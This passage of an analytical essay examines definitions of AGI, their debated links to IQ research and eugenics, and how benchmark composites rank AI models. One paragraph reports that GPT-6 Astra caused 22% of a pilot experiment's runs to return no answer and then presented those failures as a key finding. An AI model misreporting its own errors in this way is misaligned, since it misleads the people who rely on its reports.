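Here π is the agent, which is any rule that picks an action based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)). The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays between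 0 and 1.

In a made-up example with two environments, the simpler has K = 3 and so a weight of 1/8, and the more complicated has K = 5 and a weight of 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second scores 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.1125. A specialist that earns a perfect 1 in the second and 0 in the first scores only about 0.031. An agent gets a high total by doing well in many environments, above all in the simple ones. Nobody can calculate the real total, because the list of environments is infinite and no program can work out K in every case. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length.

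Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' informal definitions of intelligence had in common, so their work owes something to psychology. But their formula doesn't rest on IQ research. It contains no test scores, reference population or factor analysis, and it would apply to a thermostat as readily as to a person. It does put every possible agent on a single scale, which critics dislike for reasons unrelated to the formula's origins.

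The definition in OpenAI's charter is even more clearly independent of IQ research. Checking whether a system beats people at most economically valuable work requires a list of jobs, a way of valuing them and a comparison of the results. A machine with a superb score on every IQ test would not qualify if it couldn't do the jobs. The definition has other problems, since it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or to their market value, and it ignores unpaid work such as caring for a parent. Bender and Hanna add that OpenAI has suggested its own board will decide when a system counts as AGI, which is a good reason to distrust the definition but is unrelated to psychometrics.

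Other definitions follow the same pattern:

- François Chollet, in 2019, defined a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it already knows and has experienced.
- Pei Wang, in 2022, defined it as adapting to an environment without enough knowledge or resources.
- Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, describe AGI in a line that Globaia quotes as "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment".

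In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell uses a broader definition, under which something is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. This is very far removed from IQ testing. His example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims for longer when it senses more glucose.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) likewise reports that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to research on human intelligence. The paper calls this surprising because psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence. Bender (2026), by contrast, calls human intelligence an ill-defined concept "based on race science". The everyday word "intelligence" may well carry assumptions that the early testers gave it, and Cave's history of its spread supports that suspicion. But people who never read the psychometric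 literature can hardly have based their definitions on its findings.

### A definition built on psychometrics

One prominent definition of AGI openly rests on IQ research. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a "well-educated adult" in the range and level of its mental abilities. To make this measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model that psychologists derived from a century of mental test results. The theory sorts human abilities into broad domains, such as reasoning or memory, and each domain into narrower skills. The paper's many contributors include Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has written extensively on CHC theory.

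Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten domains from the theory and gave each one 10% of a total "AGI score", at which 100% means AGI. Within a domain they divided the points among narrower abilities, so that general knowledge consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture at 2% each. They scored two models:

| Domain (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
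| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both columns are now out of date because companies have since released much stronger models. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no scores for these newer models.

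The list of domains clearly comes from tests for people. Speed has the same weight as reasoning, and includes reaction time and skill at moving a mouse pointer. Someone defining general machine intelligence from scratch would be unlikely to think of either. Bender imagines a machine made of rocks and tides that could do everything we might want from AGI, but on a geological timescale, and asks why slowness should disqualify it. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring the capabilities of a mind, so it isn't enough to reply that a machine that takes a million years to answer would be useless.

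This definition does have a link to the 1994 statement, because Raymond Cattell and John Carroll, two of the three psychologists CHC theory is named after, are on Gottfredson's list of signatories. (The Horn on the list is Joseph Horn, not the theory's John Horn, and Raymond Cattell is not the James McKeen Cattell who coined "mental tests".) Hanna and Bender emphasized this link in their December 2025 podcast, and Bender summed it up as "Scratch an AGI definition, find a eugenicist." Hanna read out criticism of Cattell for combining eugenics with Beyondism, a religion he invented, and for thanking white supremacists in the preface to his book about it.

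The slogan is false for Legg and Hutter's formula and OpenAI's charter, but it describes this definition's ancestry accurately. It is harder to establish whether Cattell's politics influenced the ten domains. The domains contain nothing about race, heredity or reproduction. CHC theory groups skills by how test scores correlate, and other psychologists can recalculate those correlations without sharing Cattell's beliefs. To show that his politics shaped the definition, a critic would have to find a domain or a weight that makes sense only on eugenic assumptions.

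Bender describes CHC theory as a way to rank people against each other "by this one g factor". This is mistaken as a description of the AGI score, because Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain the same weight, however closely it correlates with g, and they compare a model with fixed standards instead of ranking it within a population. Hanna argues more carefully that adding the domains up into one number is still the eugenicists' project, however many domains there are. This objection applies equally to any single scale, including one that isn't derived from psychology.

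Two other criticisms from the same podcast are stronger. In the general knowledge section, a top mark in the American Advanced Placement exam in US history earns a point, and the history categories are European, US and world history, as in the exam system. Hanna calls this centred on the United States and Europe. The Army Alpha test had the same flaw when it asked recruits about Crisco and Brooklyn's baseball team. Immigrants lose nothing under the AGI definition, but a "well-educated adult" in Lagos or Jakarta might not recognise its standard.

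The second criticism concerns validity, or whether a test measures what its makers think it does. One sample task for working memory gives the system the list 10, 20, 30 and asks it to append 40 and then reverse the order. Bender joked that by this standard her Python script was 1% AGI. That exaggerates, since one sample task doesn't earn a whole point, but the problem is real. Psychologists validated such tasks on people, and a test that is informative about a person may reveal almost nothing about a program, so anyone who wants to use it on machines has to validate it again.

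### Differences between people and the breadth of one system

The reversed list is a good test for people because those who do well on it also tend to do well on other mental tests. The g factor summarises this pattern in how people differ from one another, whereas AGI is supposed to refer to the breadth of what a single system can do.

General ability and g can each exist without the other. If everyone had the same score on every test, there would be no differences to correlate and therefore no g, yet people could still read, plan a journey and learn to cook. If a thousand pocket calculators with chips of different speeds were timed on addition, multiplication and square roots, the faster ones would do better on all three, so the scores would correlate strongly. A single factor would account for most of the variation, and a statistician could call it the calculators' g, even though none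 of them can summarise a letter.

Gignac and Szodorai do apply g to machines. They describe AGI as a reflection of the shared variance in the performance of artificial systems. To study it, researchers would give many systems many tests and look for what the scores have in common, as Spearman did with people. The idea is coherent, but a company that promises to build AGI can't mean this, because a single machine has no variance between systems. The "Levels of AGI" framework that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 is closer to the usual meaning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* describes the framework as separating how well a system performs specific tasks from how wide a range of tasks it can handle.

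Some talk about AI does mix up the two ideas. Picturing a vastly superhuman AI as a person with an IQ of 900, for example, misuses a measure from intelligence testing. On the modern scale, a score of 900 would be more than 53 standard deviations above the average for humans, a population the machine doesn't belong to.

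## Does the critique still work without the claim about ancestry?

A critic of AGI can set aside Galton, transhumanism and Microsoft's citation and still object to how people use the idea of intelligence now. This objection avoids the genetic fallacy because it is about choices AI researchers are making today. It is easier to defend than the argument from ancestry, but it supports a weaker charge.

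### A word that describes and praises

Cave asks what people have used the concept of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. He treats the concept as value-laden, meaning that calling someone intelligent, like calling them healthy, expresses approval as well as describing them, whereas calling them tall only describes them. Anyone who defines intelligence therefore has to decide which abilities deserve approval.

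People have long used that approval to justify power. Aristotle held that those who lack reason are slaves by nature and better off under a master, and defenders of European empires later applied much the same argument to whole peoples. Cave's case therefore doesn't depend on eugenics, which came more than two thousand years after Aristotle. But such a long history explains little about AI in particular.

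Cave suggests five ways in which the legacy may affect debates about AI:

- People overrate intelligence. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence", which leaves out hard work, kindness and much else.
- The cult of brilliance may keep women and Black people out of the technology industry.
- The old link between intelligence and mastering nature encourages people to expect AI to fix climate change, when they may need to consume less.
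- Commentators worry about lawyers losing their jobs more than about poor and marginalised people, whom automated systems are likelier to harm.
- People who assume that the clever are entitled to rule will expect a superintelligent machine to enslave them.

He offers these as hypotheses, and the evidence for them is uneven. The second has some support, since a 2015 study that Cave cites found fewer women and African Americans in academic fields whose members prize raw brilliance. The fourth is less convincing now that developers test their models on legal and financial work, which gives lawyers a reason to worry that has nothing to do with class prejudice. The fifth may explain why the fear of superintelligence appeals to some people, but that wouldn't show that the fear is unjustified.

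### What IQ tests predict

Cave takes no side on the science of general intelligence, and he calls the idea of abandoning the word "quixotic". Psychometricians do take a side, defending IQ tests on two main grounds. One is reliability, which means that people who take the test twice get similar scores. If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 15, the typical error in a score is 15 × √(1 − 0.9), or just under 5 points. That is respectable, but consistent scores don't show that a test measures intelligence.

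The better defence is that intelligence tests predict other outcomes. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) notes that researchers link IQ to health, lifespan, education and occupation. In one of the studies it cites, Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between a general factor in ability tests at age 11 and a general factor in national exam results at 16. To predict exam results that well, the ability tests must measure something.

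Critics answer that the reasoning is circular. The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) cites the line to support this objection. The paper argues that psychologists set aside most of what people mean by intelligence and kept the part that such tests can measure. Exam results offer a partial reply, because a chemistry exam isn't an intelligence test. But exams call for similar skills, and where schools use test scores to decide who gets into academic classes, the scores help to produce the success they predict. Choosing exam results as the outcome that matters is also a value judgement, though most parents share it.

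The critics also answer that cultures disagree about what intelligence is. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham proposed in 2019 to avoid the problem by studying only the g factor, which they found in samples from 31 non-Western countries. This is good evidence that the correlations between mental tests aren't unique to Western countries. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that g doesn't help define the narrower abilities, such as working memory, that also interest psychologists. Finding g in two countries also can't show that the same score means the same thing in both.

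### From IQ tests to definitions of AGI

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that AI benchmarks, which combine test data with a method of scoring, depend on the same kinds of choice as IQ tests. Somebody has to pick the tasks and decide what a good score should predict. SuperGLUE, a benchmark for English, averages scores on eight tasks into one measure of progress towards "general-purpose language understanding". HELM, a later benchmark, also tests whether a model can detect abusive language, and its makers say they chose tasks for their social importance. Benchmarks can also be self-fulfilling, as school selection can, because funders back the kinds of model that score well and other kinds fall further behind.

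Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that once researchers have made these choices, they should judge the findings by the evidence alone.

Definitions of AGI involve even wider choices. *Unsocial Intelligence* compares two proposed tests. One, from DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, rewards commercial skill by requiring an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Apple's Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine enter an average American home and make coffee, which takes dexterity and common sense. Many definitions measure only how well a system achieves its goals, so a machine that filled the world with paperclips could count as brilliant if that was its goal. Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging which goals are worthwhile might instead build machines that can refuse a bad order.

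*Unsocial Intelligence* warns that definitions of AGI differ so much that its sceptics, among them Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. The warning is a good one, and it comes from people who share much of the critique. The paper finds that only one family of definitions takes g from human psychology. It wants researchers to state their value-laden assumptions so that other people can dispute them, but it doesn't regard having such assumptions as a flaw.

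Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and want the field to give up AGI as its guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of Consensus:** people use one term for different goals and think they agree.
- **Supercharging Bad Science:** vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can test.
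- **Presuming Value-Neutrality:** researchers present a social or political choice as a technical one.
- **Goal Lottery:** luck and incentives decide which goals catch on.
- **Generality Debt:** a promise of generality lets developers put off deciding what a system is for.
- **Normalized Exclusion:** affected communities and other disciplines get little say.

The critics cite Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as a definition wrongly presumed to be neutral. They are partly right, because the formula counts success at any goal and gives simple environments the most weight, and both are choices. But every measurement involves such choices. A car's fuel economy leaves out comfort, and nobody thinks that makes the figure political. To show that a definition is political in a stronger sense, a critic has to say whom it disadvantages.

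The point about generality is more practical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that "general" can mean in machine learning, including handling many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data and accepting several kinds of input, so a developer who announces a more general model may mean any of them. The trap is named after "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. A company that sells a model for everything can likewise put off asking which users need it and which failures would hurt them most.

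Defenders of AGI can reply that the goal only needs a better definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out. But they argue that a single unifying goal conflicts with pursuing many specific ones, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" attract hype however carefully researchers define them. If the field insists on one goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings. This proposal is the weakest part of their case, because people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI.

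### Can one scale rank every mind?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the most careful version of Hanna's objection to combining abilities into one number. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. To rank all intelligent beings on that basis, someone would have to list the kinds of task, give each a weight, measure performance and combine the results. They argue that for any way of doing this, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. For example, nothing in nature determines how much it should count against apes that they can't spell, or against people that they can't sense electric fields in water.

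Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in drafting reports, and system B scores 70 and 80. With equal weights, both average 75. If mathematics counts for 60%, A wins by 78 to 74, and if it counts for 40%, B wins by 76 to 72. But a system C that scores 95 and 85 beats both whatever the weights, so some comparisons aren't arbitrary even if every way of ranking all systems is.

How often a case like C's comes up depends on how strongly abilities correlate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak", and they point to animals with a few remarkable skills and many gaps. The correlations don't look weak among language models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found that the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests correlated positively, with a general factor much like the one in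 human data. Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, tended to score higher on this factor.

As with people, the general factor summarises the differences without explaining them. Larger models could get better at everything, and developers also train for the same popular benchmarks. The factor also doesn't help anyone compare a language model with an octopus or a self-driving car, which is the kind of wider comparison that Chilson and Schwitzgebel mainly reject.

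### A tie and a 17-point gap

The research group Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one number for comparing models over time. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a large difference between them on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the models' output against the standard for employees, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

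The index correctly identified two of the strongest models available, but it did not show a difference in how well they did a particular organisation's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give a reason in their account of an earlier round. Benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, whereas Epoch's tasks also require a model to gather context and use judgement. In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated the failures as a key finding about the models. A test of questions with known answers would be unlikely to expose this mistake.

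Splitting the index by field recovers some of the lost detail. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering.

The hand-graded average is also a single number, and it rests on few tasks. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the earlier round had 11. If those were equally weighted, full marks instead of zero on one task would raise a model's average by 9 points. Hong and colleagues had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. That makes sense for finding what is left to automate, but leaving out a task that a model does well lowers its average.

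A third composite, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), puts GPT-6.2 Astra first. Kan and colleagues chose 11 fields in which they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately left out government and real estate. So within a single month, the same two models tied, Fable 5.2 won, or GPT-6.2 Astra won, depending on who picked the tasks. This is what we should expect of close rivals if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right. The index still isn't useless, because no sensible choice of tasks would put either model behind GPT-4.

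Someone deciding whether to use a model also needs to know where it fails, which an overall score can't show. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for intellectual work on a computer, but finds that it is still well behind people in important areas.

### Is a value-laden definition a racist one?

A definition can be value-laden without being racist. Health, for example, is a value-laden concept that people have put to racist use. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright described a mental illness that supposedly made enslaved people run away. Doctors who measure blood pressure today also rely on a judgement about which bodily states are good, but not on Cartwright's. Similarly, OpenAI values paid work above unpaid work in its charter, a choice that is open to criticism but has no racial content.

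A measure can disadvantage some racial groups without mentioning race. Suppose two chatbots each answer 80% of a set of medical questions correctly in English, but when the same questions are in Hausa, one gets 75% right and the other 40%. The two would tie on an English-only benchmark, and a Nigerian clinic that relied on it might buy the one that is worse in Hausa. Evidence of this kind would show that the benchmark serves some people badly. To call it racist, a critic would also have to show that the harm falls along racial lines and that the benchmark's purpose doesn't justify leaving those people out. Anyone who thinks racism requires intent or indifference would also want to know whether the developers learned of the problem and carried on.

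Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and report that such errors persisted in commercial products more than eight years later. But labelling photos is a narrow task, so the case is evidence about how companies build and test AI in general rather than about AGI specifically.

Researchers can also choose values that work against racism. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, describe antiracist research that treats gaps in test scores as something to explain. Such research examines, for example, how teachers who expect little of Black pupils can discourage them and lower their later scores.
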